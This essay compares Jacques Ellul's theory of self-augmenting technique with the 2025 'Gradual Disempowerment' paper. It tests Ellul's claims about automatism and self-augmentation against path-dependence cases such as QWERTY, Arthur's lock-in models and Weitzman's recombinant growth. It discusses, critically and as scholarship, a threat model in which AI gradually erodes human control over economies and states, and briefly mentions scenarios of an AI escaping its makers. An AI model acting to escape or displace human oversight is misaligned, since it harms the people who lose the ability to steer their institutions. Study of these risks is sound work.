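# Jacques Ellul's self-augmenting technique and the argument for gradual disempowerment by AI

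## Ellul's book and the 2025 paper

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist, professor of law and lay theologian. In *The Technological Society* (1964; first published in French in 1954), he argued that efficient methods spread through modern life because they are efficient, without anyone choosing or steering their advance. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They warned of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society through many small replacements of people by AI, with no sudden takeover. Neither argument depends on anyone, human or machine, seeking power. Ellul thought that people had already lost control by the middle of the twentieth century, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and governments still broadly give people what they want, and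 fear that this will end.

### Ellul and the book

Ellul grew up poor in Bordeaux and spent nearly all his life there. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay for the book's anniversary, traces his thought to his discovery of Karl Marx and Protestant Christianity in the early 1930s. Marx's account of capitalism explained to him why his father was out of work. Ellul rejected communism, but Marx remained the main influence on his sociology, and in the book technique takes the central place that capital had for Marx. After the Vichy government dismissed him from his teaching post in 1940, he farmed, raised sheep and helped the Resistance. He taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux from 1944 to 1980. He also sat on the city council for less than a year, which convinced him that politicians are powerless against bureaucracy.

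Armand Colin published *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("technique, or the stake of the century") in 1954. It got little attention, and John Wilkinson, who later translated it, could find only one review, in the London Times. Aldous Huxley, the author of *Brave New World*, recommended the book to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, as Elwell recounts in *Technique and Control* (2026). The center and the sociologist Robert K. Merton then recommended it to the New York publisher Alfred A. Knopf, which published Wilkinson's English translation in 1964 with an introduction by Merton. Its readership has grown slowly since. Elwell reports that Google Scholar lists one work citing it from 1964, 98 from 1989, 352 from 2020 and 321 from 2024.

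The English edition differs slightly from the 1954 original. Its last chapter discusses forecasts for the year 2000 that the Paris weekly *L'Express* printed in 1960, so anyone judging Ellul's foresight against later events needs to know when he wrote each passage.

### What Ellul meant by technique

Machines are only one part of what Ellul calls technique. Because the English title suggests a book about machines, he added a note for English readers that defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. Elwell divides technique into physical technology, organisation and a mindset that looks for the best means to a goal.

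Office organisation is a technique in this sense. A bureaucracy splits work into specialised posts, ranks them, hires by qualification, writes down its procedures and treats every case alike, and it could do all this with pen and paper. Propaganda is another technique, in which organisations use social science and experience to get people to buy, vote, cheer or hate as the organisation's goals require. A third is vocational guidance, in which counsellors test people's aptitudes and match them to occupations that custom or inclination might once have decided. Ellul discusses propaganda and vocational guidance in a chapter on "human techniques", along with education, sport and medicine.

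Machines still matter because, as Ellul wrote, the machine "represents the ideal toward which technique strives". The New Atlantis illustrates this with the industrial city. Factories fitted badly into existing society, and technique was the work of adapting the rest of society to them, first with housing near the factory gates and then with streets for heavy traffic.

When Ellul sent a summary of his argument to a conference in Santa Barbara in 1962, Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, replied that the notion of technique was too broad. Ellul's own text partly supports Piel. Ellul counts popular amusement as a technique, yet calls it "spontaneous and nondeliberate" because it comes from the crowd's need, unlike propaganda, which an organiser decides to produce. This fits poorly with a definition that starts from methods rationally arrived at.

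Efficiency is the result obtained per unit of input, by some stated measure, and which method is most efficient can change with the measure. Ellul's phrase "absolute efficiency" leaves the measure out. A school that drills its pupils for standardised tests may do very well by marks gained per hour of teaching but badly by understanding gained per hour. Elwell makes the related point that whether an organisation seeks short-term or long-term efficiency can make a large difference to its effects on society, on the environment and on its own survival.

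Every society has had techniques, even if only striking a flint for a spark, but Ellul thought their place in life had changed. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) summarises his view that people in earlier times applied techniques in a few areas, made little attempt to perfect them, and seldom passed them from one region to the next, so each community could fit its techniques to the life it wanted. Ellul dated the change to the end of the eighteenth century and the beginning of the nineteenth, when he thought five conditions coincided: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to be reshaped, and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. On this account, modern technique had a contingent beginning that depended partly on human intention, and his claim that no one steers it concerns what happened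 afterwards.

### The six characteristics

Ellul argued that modern technique has six characteristics. Automatism means that once people have measured the available methods, they adopt the most efficient one without any real choice. Self-augmentation means that technique grows out of earlier technique, irreversibly and at an increasing rate, while human intervention becomes less and less decisive. Monism means that all techniques share one character, so people cannot keep the good uses and drop the bad. The necessary linking of techniques means that a new method in one field creates needs that only new methods in other fields can meet. Universalism means that technique spreads to every country and every kind of activity. Autonomy means that technique develops according to its own requirements, without economic, political or moral limits from outside.

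The New Atlantis instead lists seven. It adds rationality and artificiality, which Ellul set aside as already well understood, and does not list the linking of techniques separately.

Ellul's argument depends mostly on automatism and self-augmentation. He uses automatism to argue that no single adoption is a real decision, and self-augmentation to argue that adoptions accumulate and do not reverse. He concluded that technique is autonomous, but this conclusion loses much of its support if either claim fails. Monism, linking and universalism mainly concern how far technique reaches and how closely its parts are connected.

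Ellul often writes as if technique acted on its own, requiring some things and permitting others. Heystee takes this as only a way of writing, since technique exists only where people practise it or machines carry it out. If Heystee is right, every pressure Ellul describes has to work through what particular people do and their reasons for doing it.

### The 2025 paper

*Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors: Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas, who contributed equally, with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Kulveit works in a research group at Charles University in Prague, Krueger at the University of Montreal and Duvenaud at the University of Toronto. The other three work at organisations including the British funding agency ARIA and the forecasting platform Metaculus. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in January 2025, and the second version is dated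 29 January.

A version for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) followed in July 2025 under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The abstract changed little, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues replaced implicit alignment with human "interests" with implicit alignment with human "preferences". The change bears on the argument because what people prefer can differ from what is good for them, and "preferences" fits the authors' own definitions better.

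The argument concerns societal systems, meaning large structures such as the economy, culture or a state, which people influence and which shape their lives. Kulveit and colleagues set out six claims, in this order:

1. Societal systems are fairly well aligned at present: they broadly produce what people want. Nothing about the systems makes this automatic.
2. Two things maintain the alignment. People act on the systems deliberately, for instance by voting, and the systems rely on human labour and thought. The effect of this reliance is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.
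3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can worsen trouble in the rest. Money can buy influence over policy, for example, and the policy can bring in more money.
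6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. In the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The first two claims describe the world as it is. The third is conditional, and the list doesn't explain why its condition would be met. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains this through incentives. It predicts that firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI, and that much the same will happen among states. This is the part of the paper that most resembles Ellul, though the resemblance is hard to see from the list alone.

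In AI research, "alignment" normally refers to whether a single AI system does what its designers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to whole societies, defining societal alignment as the degree to which a societal system produces what people want, individually or collectively. They say they are not calling present institutions ethical or just, and they note that markets have served repugnant demands, including demand for human trafficking. The definition does not settle whose wants count when people want different things. This matters little when the question is whether people as a whole keep any influence, but it matters more when some people gain from a change and others lose.

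People maintain explicit alignment through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment arises because the system needs human work and thought. "Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates this with coffee. A person in a rich country can count on being able to buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas help supply it, mostly out of self-interest. None of them has to care about the drinker. They supply the coffee because the drinker has money, and the drinker has money mainly because someone needs the drinker's work. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI takes over the work, money by default stops going mainly to workers, which removes the basis for the arrangement that supplied the coffee.

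The distinction between the two kinds is less clear than the terms suggest. In its second claim, *Gradual Disempowerment* counts consumer choice as explicit action. Later it describes most everyday buying as implicit and keeps "explicit" for purchases that people make to express their values. The later usage seems more helpful, since few people buy coffee to influence the economy.

Disempowerment can be relative, where people lose their share of influence but still live well, or absolute, where they can no longer secure even basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues do not apply this distinction to the coffee drinker, but the example can be extended to both cases. In the relative case, the drinker lives on dividends or a state income and may drink better coffee than ever, but less and less of the economy responds to human customers. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land,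 energy and raw materials, until people can no longer afford coffee and then food. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the relative case an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose. A reader who cares mainly about living standards may disagree, and for that reader the argument depends on whether the relative case leads to the absolute one.

### How the two works are connected

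The 2025 preprint does not cite Ellul, though it does cite one of his contemporaries, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Its nearest link to Ellul's tradition is a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe on technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change more than people's choices do. Academics have long charged Ellul with holding that view. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe for the idea that economic and military competition limits what societies can choose in the long run. Some of them may still have read Ellul, but because there is no record of borrowing, any likeness between the arguments has to be shown by comparing their steps.

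Others have already applied Ellul's ideas to AI. In 2023, Heystee used them to criticise mainly the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of the Center for AI Safety, arguing that the loss of control they fear has already happened. Those warnings mostly concern an AI that escapes its makers and pursues its own goals. Kulveit and colleagues present their scenario as an alternative to such abrupt takeovers, so Heystee's criticism does not apply to it unchanged. Elwell, writing after the 2025 paper, expects advanced AI to give large organisations more power and control over people. This differs from both other worries, because an organisation can gain more control over people while still needing their work.

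In competitive selection, firms, states or practices that use a more effective method grow or survive at the expense of those that do not. This may explain why efficient methods spread even where some people would rather refuse them. In path dependence, early events lock in one method even where another would have served better. Clear cases of this count against automatism, because the most efficient method lost.

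Two questions remain. Which mechanisms in Ellul's book and the 2025 paper are the same, rather than just similar in wording? And which of Ellul's claims are stronger than his arguments, or events in the seventy years since he wrote, can support?

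## Automatic choice: why the most efficient method is said to win

Ellul began his account of automatism with the slogan "the one best way". When one method is plainly the most efficient, he wrote, "the technical movement becomes self-directing". This account concerns the choice between technical methods. He argued separately that people who keep to non-technical means lose to rivals who use technical ones. No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010) reprints the opening of the passage on automatism.

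In steps, the argument is:

1. People can measure what each available method achieves.
2. The measurements put the methods in order, from most to least efficient.
3. Once people know the order, nothing remains for them to decide.
4. So the person who seems to choose only records the result.

Ellul defended the third step by comparing it to arithmetic. He thought that people no more choose between two measured methods than they choose whether 4 is greater than 3, and that a machine could make the same selection. He also wrote that an operation surgeons could not formerly perform, and now can, "is not an object of choice."

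Ellul's surgical example supports less than he wanted, because he infers what surgeons will do from what they can do. Suppose that a new heart operation kills one patient in ten and gives the other nine twenty more years, while drugs give every patient ten years. The operation is far better on average (18 years against 10), but some patients will still refuse it, perhaps because they have an eight-year-old child and want to be sure of seeing the child grow up. They can do so without misunderstanding the numbers. The new operation does force patients to make a decision they didn't face before, and those who refuse may have to explain why to relatives. This pressure is real, and Ellul may have had it in mind, but a patient under pressure to choose one way still has a choice.

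### Efficiency by which measure?

The arithmetic works because 3 and 4 lie on a single scale, but methods usually differ in several ways. If one method scores 4 for speed and 3 for safety, and another scores 3 for speed and 4 for safety, neither ranks higher until someone decides how much speed a unit of safety is worth.

The difficulty remains even with only one product to count. Suppose method A yields 100 units of grain in nine years out of ten and nothing in the tenth, while method B yields 90 units every year.

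| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yield per year | 90 | 90 | Neither |
| Yield in the best year | 100 | 90 | A |
| Yield in the worst year | 0 | 90 | B |
| Years in which it yields more | 9 | 1 | A |

A company with farms in many regions can ignore the bad years, since its farms will not all have them at once, but a family that lives on its own crop cannot. The family could cover the bad year exactly by storing 10 units in each good year, but only if grain keeps perfectly and the bad year comes last. If the bad year comes first, the family has nothing stored. The company and the family both have complete and accurate figures, and they have good reason to pick different methods.

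Ellul anticipated this objection. He conceded that people appear to choose when they give up a method that was excellent from one point of view, but he thought they do so only because analysis has shown that the method is less efficient from another. One of his examples, giving up high production for steadier production, is nearly the move from A to B, and he treated it as one more improvement in method.

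This reply doesn't work, because the yields don't determine which point of view to take. An actuary can calculate how much average yield a farmer would give up for a certain degree of safety, but has to ask how much the farmer is willing to give up. Ellul could answer that in practice nobody asks, because a ministry counts tonnes per hectare out of habit and farmers follow its advice. That is often true, and it makes the choice of measure hard to notice. Still, somebody in the ministry once chose tonnes per hectare, and the ministry could choose a different measure.

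Ellul's remark about the machine has proved a good prediction. Route planners now select the quickest road for millions of drivers. But a route planner can do this only after someone has decided that it should minimise time, and a driver who wants to avoid tolls or motorways can change the setting and get a different road. The machine replaces the person at the third step of Ellul's argument, when the options have already been ranked, which leaves open who decides what to rank them by.

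### The typewriter keyboard

Path dependence poses a different problem for Ellul's claim, because an inferior method might win even where everybody agrees on how to measure efficiency. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the standard keyboard, named after the first six letters on its top row, the best-known example. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at something close to this layout by 1873, after years of rearranging the keys to stop his machine's metal typebars from jamming. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

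During that decade, engineers built typewriters that did not jam in this way, and two commercially successful makes offered a keyboard with a more sensible layout. Its home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly to QWERTY, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used the QWERTY layout from the start. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY, and each new QWERTY typist gave offices a reason to buy the machine. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys quite cheaply, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. On this account, a small early lead was enough for QWERTY to win, without anyone comparing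 all the layouts and finding it the best.

David also accepted that a much better layout existed, which August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the Navy recovered the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's layout within ten days of full-time work. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior and concluded that it was about as good as any alternative.

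Liebowitz and Margolis retold the story for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), including their search for the Navy report. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute. A second group of 18, retrained on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and improved by 28%. But the report measured the two groups' progress differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but compared the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, which hid much of the QWERTY group's early progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also cite Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor, who reported that Dvorak himself had run the experiment.

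Strong carried out a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then trained alongside ten typists of matching skill who practised on QWERTY, and the Dvorak group improved more slowly. Strong advised the government not to switch.

Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who assisted David with the 1985 article, reviews the dispute fairly in *Path Dependence*. He accepts that retraining existing typists would cost more than it gained. But he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY first won, through typing schools and manuals that taught touch typing only for that layout. They argued that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that the makers did. Puffert also cites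 an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives.

So the keyboard is a weaker counterexample to automatism than its fame suggests. The rival layout's advantage is somewhere between nothing and a tenth, and for anyone who already types, the effort of relearning probably outweighs it. Ellul could say that the most efficient method won after all, once we include the effort of changing. But "most efficient" then means most efficient given whatever people happened to adopt earlier. If we count every obstacle to change as a loss of efficiency, almost anything that people go on using will turn out to be efficient, and we will learn very little from the claim that efficient methods win.

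### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the argument a general form in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He considered methods with increasing returns, which means that a method's returns rise as more people adopt it, for instance because users discover improvements. People arrive one at a time and choose whichever method offers them the higher return at that moment.

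The basic version has two kinds of people, in equal numbers, who arrive in random order. In the figures that Puffert adapts from Arthur, half of them initially get a benefit of 10 from method A and 8 from method B, and the other half get the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a method add 1 to the benefit for everyone who adopts it later. Suppose that after 70 arrivals chance has given A 45 users and B 25. Someone who naturally prefers B would now get 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 from A and 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 from B. If the next arrival adopts A, then even people who naturally prefer B do better with A, and B never gains another user. B might have won if the same people had arrived in a different order. An observer who knew all the benefits but not the order of arrival could predict that one method would take the whole market, but not which one.

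Ellul can easily answer this version. Neither method was better for everybody, so no best method lost. Arthur's second version is harder for him to answer. In it, everyone has the same payoffs, which rise in even steps.

| Earlier adoptions of the method | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A pays | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Method B pays | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

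The first person compares 10 with 4 and takes A. After ten adoptions of A the next person compares 11 with 4, since nobody has tried B, and takes A as well. After ninety, the comparison is 19 with 4. If we count people in groups of ten, 100 adopters of A receive 1,450 between them. The same 100 people would have received 1,750 from B. (The size of the group matters. With 70 adopters the two totals are equal, and with fewer A is better.)

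Each person in this run chooses as Ellul described, by comparing two measured results and taking the larger, which a machine could do for them. Yet the method that spreads is the worse one for the group. So even if Ellul's four steps held for every adoption, it would not follow that the most efficient method wins overall.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis replied that real people are not so passive, and that anyone who knows the figures and owns method B, through a patent for example, can profit by getting it started. With Arthur's numbers, the owner could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, a total of 90. B would then yield 10, as much as A yields with no users, and people would adopt it without being paid. The owner could recover the 90 from later adopters, who stand to gain far more. A known and avoidable mistake can last only if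 somebody knows that B is better but nobody can profit from knowing it, a combination Liebowitz and Margolis thought rare.

They also separated such avoidable mistakes from cases where the better method becomes apparent only afterwards. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that their classification is of little use to historians and misleading for policy. Puffert too thinks it leaves out much of what makes the subject interesting, since people adopting a new method can rarely foresee how it will develop. But the distinction is useful for testing Ellul, who claimed only that the best method wins after people have measured the alternatives. A society that settles on a poor method out of ignorance does not contradict him. His claim does cover fewer cases as a result, because people adopt a great many methods before anyone has the measurements. A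 case would contradict him if people knew of a better method, could have adopted it, and for a long time did not.

### Wagons, reactors and machine tools

Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in very small wagons, which the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking in 1915. As Puffert recounts, the historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' own control would have saved about 56% of the relevant operating costs and earned society a return of about 24% a year. Van Vleck had earlier defended the small wagons, arguing that they let customers take small deliveries and save on road haulage, but Scott found that few customers benefited.

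Ownership and law kept the small wagons in use. Collieries and other businesses owned many of them, and regulations obliged the railways either to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. A railway also wouldn't have saved much until a large share of the old wagons had gone. The wagons disappeared soon after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. It took more than thirty years and a political act to remove them, though an admirer of Ellul might still call this a delay rather than a defeat. The case also returns to the question of how efficiency is measured, because replacing the wagons was efficient for the country but unprofitable for the railway companies, which made the decision.

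Governments have sometimes openly put another goal ahead of efficiency. Most nuclear power stations use a "light-water" reactor, which engineers adapted from a design for submarines. According to the economist Robin Cowan, whose work Puffert summarises, the United States hurried it into civilian use during the Cold War because showing the world a peaceful use of nuclear technology mattered more than finding the best design. The experience engineers gained with it then made it the sensible choice for the next reactor. Cowan thought there were good scientific reasons to believe that other designs might have been better if they had been developed equally. No one did that, so his view remains untested.

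The historian David Noble's account of machine tools, *Forces of Production* (1984), centres on managers' interests. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways of automating the machines that cut metal parts. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements so it could repeat them. With numerical control, programmers away from the shop floor worked out the movements from a drawing and supplied them on tape. Numerical control won, and Noble argued that managers favoured it largely because it took control of the work away from machinists. He also argued that the US Air Force, which paid for much of the development, cared more about performance than about cost.

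The obvious objection to Noble is that record-playback can reproduce only what a machinist can do by hand, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curves too complex for that. This seems to explain well what happened in aircraft plants. It explains less about workshops that made simpler parts, where record-playback might have worked well if anyone had spent about as much on it as on numerical control. Critics also note that shops with numerical control still needed skilled machinists, so managers who had hoped to do without them could not.

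Even if Noble overstated the managers' motives, his case shows how easily a dispute about interests can pass for a dispute about efficiency. A manager may count less dependence on skilled workers as an advantage of numerical control, while a machinist would count it as a loss, even if both agree on how many parts an hour each machine cuts.

### Patents that firms buy and do not use

Ellul saw evidence for automatism in a practice that looks like an exception to it. Firms buy the patents on new machines and never build them, often because their existing machines have not yet paid for themselves. By the logic of automatism, each better machine should immediately replace the one before. Capitalist firms cannot afford to keep up, so they hold the new machines back, and Ellul took their resistance as a sign of how seriously technical progress threatened them. Here he followed Marx, who had expected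 capitalism to fall because it could not absorb the productive forces it had released.

Automatism fails in this case as a claim about which methods people adopt. The firm has measured the new machine and knows that it is better, but leaves the patent unused. The first two steps of Ellul's argument hold, but the firm still has to decide whether to use the machine.

Ellul cannot easily defend the claim that the most efficient method wins by measuring efficiency in profit. Shelving the machine may be the most efficient way to make a profit, and a computer with the firm's accounts could recommend it. But the owners' interest in profit would then be an economic limit on technique, and his claim that technique is autonomous rules out such limits.

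A more faithful reading of Ellul would treat automatism as a pressure that people can resist for a while at some cost. Patents expire, foreign competitors may not be bound by them, and the firm has to keep buying new ones. If this version is true, shelved machines should come into use soon after the patents lapse, or appear first in countries where the patents have no force. Ellul offered no evidence of this kind. Without it, nothing a firm did could show him to be wrong, because he counts every adoption as automatism and every refusal as resistance to it.

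Suppression is also easier to suspect than to prove. Dvorak once suggested that typewriter makers had conspired against his keyboard because faster typists would need fewer machines. David mentions this theory but sets it aside, and his own explanation doesn't require a conspiracy. By Liebowitz and Margolis's account, the keyboard had little advantage for the makers to suppress.

### Where automatism holds

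Automatism describes well what happens once someone has fixed both the goal and the measure. An engineer who has to lift a given volume of water at the lowest cost over twenty years can read the right pump off a table, and another competent engineer would buy the same one. Neither needs much personal judgment, and if the price of electricity changes, both change their choice in the same way. Ellul was right that modern organisations are full of choices like this, and that the people who make them often had no part in setting the measure.

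The results must also be known in time, and they must not depend too heavily on what other people choose. If they do, the outcome may resemble Arthur's second model, where everyone takes the better payoff and the group ends up worse off. A pump meets both conditions fairly well, but a keyboard or a reactor design does not.

Kulveit and colleagues can rely on this narrower claim instead of Ellul's stronger one, that measurement leaves nobody anything to choose. Their prediction that firms will hand decisions to AI assumes that profit is the measure and that firms which ignore it will fall behind. They still need to explain why firms and governments cannot simply adopt a different measure, and Ellul's argument about 3 and 4 does not give a reason.

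## Self-augmentation: how technique is said to grow from its own results

Automatism concerns the choice among methods that people already have. To explain where new methods come from, Ellul relied on self-augmentation, the growth of technique out of earlier technique. Critics dismissed this as a "mythical exaggeration". More than twenty years after first making the claim, Ellul, in *The Technological System* (1977), defended it with a more careful definition. Everything happens, he wrote, "as if the technological system were growing by an internal, intrinsic force". (The translator of this later book uses "technology" where Wilkinson used "technique".)

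The "as if" is needed because Ellul thought that people, not machines, do the inventing. Their training, their jobs and their enthusiasm for progress lead nearly all of them to add to technique, whether or not they mean to. He compared the result to a market, which arises from many people buying and selling, even though none of them set out to create it.

Ellul described three ways technique grows from its own results. People make small improvements to the methods they use, combine existing methods into new ones, and turn to technique to solve problems that technique has caused.

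### Small improvements

Ellul thought that progress comes less from famous inventions than from thousands of small changes by people nobody remembers. By 1977 he was arguing that a contributor "need not be intelligent or educated" and only has to know one speciality well and keep trying things until something works. He regarded technicians as interchangeable because anyone with the right training could do this.

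Ellul's best evidence for self-augmentation is that people in different places often invent the same thing at about the same time. Several countries claim to have invented the cinema, the telephone, the radio and the car. Ellul inferred that people with the same equipment and the same problems will find the same solutions. He doubted that countries gain much by stealing technical secrets, since any advanced country could soon work them out for itself.

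This is a good argument that no single inventor matters much. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell, so we would probably have had telephones without Bell. But it doesn't follow that technique could do without inventors in general. A school that can replace any one teacher within weeks would still have to close if all of them left.

Ellul's own figures show how much deliberate effort went into this growth. He reported that American spending on research and development rose from $300 million in 1946 to $25 billion in 1971, about an eightyfold increase before adjusting for inflation. He also thought that only large organisations could afford enough failed experiments, and he blamed the stagnation of French chemistry on its division among too many firms. People had to approve those budgets and mergers, but Ellul replied that such people are themselves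 products of a technical society and could hardly decide otherwise. When governments cut their budgets for space and nuclear research, he answered that growth halted in one field resumes in another. He may have been right, but he gave no way to tell a shift between fields from an overall decline.

### Problems that technique creates

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul used kitchen waste to illustrate how techniques create new problems. Households began to grind up their scraps and wash them down the drain, which polluted the rivers. Bacteria can break this waste down, but they use large amounts of oxygen, so engineers had to look for ways to add oxygen to river water.

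In 1977 Ellul added many more examples of how "technology nourishes itself with its own failures". Better packaging produces more rubbish, so cities build incinerators. Old cars pile up, so France has a plant at Athis-Mons that can crush 75,000 tons of them a year, and the state then needs an administration to collect them. Farmers who use pesticides cannot easily stop, because the insects have adapted and would do more damage than before. High-yielding varieties of rice and wheat need chemical fertiliser.

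One of Ellul's examples differs from the rest because the growth comes from a political difficulty rather than a technical problem that needs a technical solution. A government sets up an administration to build roads, hires workers and buys machinery. Eventually the country has enough roads, but the government keeps building because it will not dismiss the workers or leave the machinery idle. The workers want to keep their jobs, and a minister would rather not fight them. This difficulty is familiar, and governments sometimes overcome it by closing departments.

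Ellul concluded that only technique can deal with the damage that technique does. He defined technique so broadly that this is almost bound to be true. A city with a polluted river could ban kitchen grinders and send inspectors to enforce the ban. But Ellul counts law and administration as techniques when people design them to get results, so the ban would be one more technique. If we use the word only for machines and engineering, his conclusion becomes much more interesting, but the ban would be a counterexample.

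The size of the new problems also matters. Suppose that every solution leaves behind a problem half as large as the one it solved. The chain never quite ends, but all the problems together (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on) add up to only twice the first one, and people can soon ignore the new ones. If each new problem is instead one and a half times as large as the last, the sixth is more than seven times the size of the first. Ellul showed that such chains exist, but his pessimism is justified only if most of them grow, and he did not try to measure them. My guess is that both kinds are common. Having to put oxygen into a river is probably a smaller problem than a dead river, but resistance to pesticides can leave a farmer worse off than at the start.

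### The two laws

Ellul summed up self-augmentation in two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation. The second is that it tends to grow geometrically, multiplying by the same amount at each step (2, 4, 8, 16), rather than arithmetically, adding the same amount (2, 4, 6, 8).

In his 1977 restatement of irreversibility, Ellul compared technical progress to counting, since one can always add another number. The comparison shows that progress can always continue, but not that it must. Ellul also limited the law to technique as a whole and accepted that a particular technique may halt for a while. This limit makes the law hard to test against history and weakens his reasons for it. Insects' adaptation to pesticides explains why farmers find it hard to return to earlier methods, much as retraining explains why typists stayed with QWERTY. But these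 are reasons for keeping particular techniques, which he exempted from the law.

Ellul based the geometric law on combinations. He argued that the inventors of the radio and the car put together parts that already existed. Each new combination becomes a part that other people can use. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the economics of innovation, illustrates this with the light bulb. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus before he found a filament that worked. Once he had a bulb, other people could use it to make desk lamps, spotlights and headlights.

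According to Ellul, four factors give 24 combinations and a fifth raises the number to 120. He called this a geometric progression, but the multiplier rises with each added factor, so the next numbers are 720 and 5,040. His figures count the possible orderings of all the factors (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Order matters for the steps of a recipe, but not for whether a radio would be useful in a car. If we count pairs instead, n techniques give n(n − 1)/2 of them.

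| Techniques | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Orderings of all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | about 2.4 billion billion |

Only the number of groups grows almost geometrically, roughly doubling with each extra technique. This error barely weakens Ellul's argument, because by any of these counts the possibilities soon grow much faster than the number of techniques. The more serious problem is that he counted what people could try, while progress depends on how much they do try and how often it works.

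### Why more combinations need not mean faster progress

Suppose a country has 100 techniques, its engineers can test 1,000 pairs a year, and one pair in a hundred yields a useful new technique.

| Years passed | Techniques | Possible pairs | Pairs tested so far | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 200 | 19,900 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 50 | 600 | 179,700 | 50,000 | 1.7% |
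| 100 | 1,100 | 604,450 | 100,000 | 0.9% |

The number of possible pairs rises more than a hundredfold over the century, but the engineers still add ten techniques every year. The number of techniques therefore grows arithmetically, which Ellul's law was meant to rule out.

The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth around the same point, that new ideas come from combining old ones. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), he concluded that growth is limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn them into something usable.

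*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates his model with figures. People start with 100 ideas, test every pair, and find that 1% are good, which gives them 49 new ideas. They test all the new pairs, find about 60 more, and repeat the process. For a while this looks like steady exponential growth, with 1.6 million new pairs to test by the fifth round, but the sixth round has 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the American economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could pay for only 21 million tests a year. From then on, additional combinations hardly matter, because nobody can afford to test them.

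Testing capacity can itself grow. In Weitzman's model, people spend part of their income on research, and successful research raises their income, so they can pay for more tests. If the share of good ideas stays the same, progress settles at a constant percentage each year, which is a geometric progression. Ellul's law could therefore hold in Weitzman's model, but mainly because people kept paying for research rather than because of the explosion of combinations Ellul describes. Growth in the model can stop altogether if ideas become harder to combine, or keep accelerating if they become easier to combine.

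Another possibility, which the article takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that better combinations become rare, though good ones do not run out. Suppose the usefulness of combinations follows a bell curve. When the best existing method scores 0, about one in two new combinations will beat it. At a score of 1, about one in six will, and at 5, people must search more than three million combinations on average to find an improvement. In Jones's model, this growing difficulty cancels out the growing number of combinations, so growth is again steady. Jones assumes that people can pick out the promising combinations without testing the rest.

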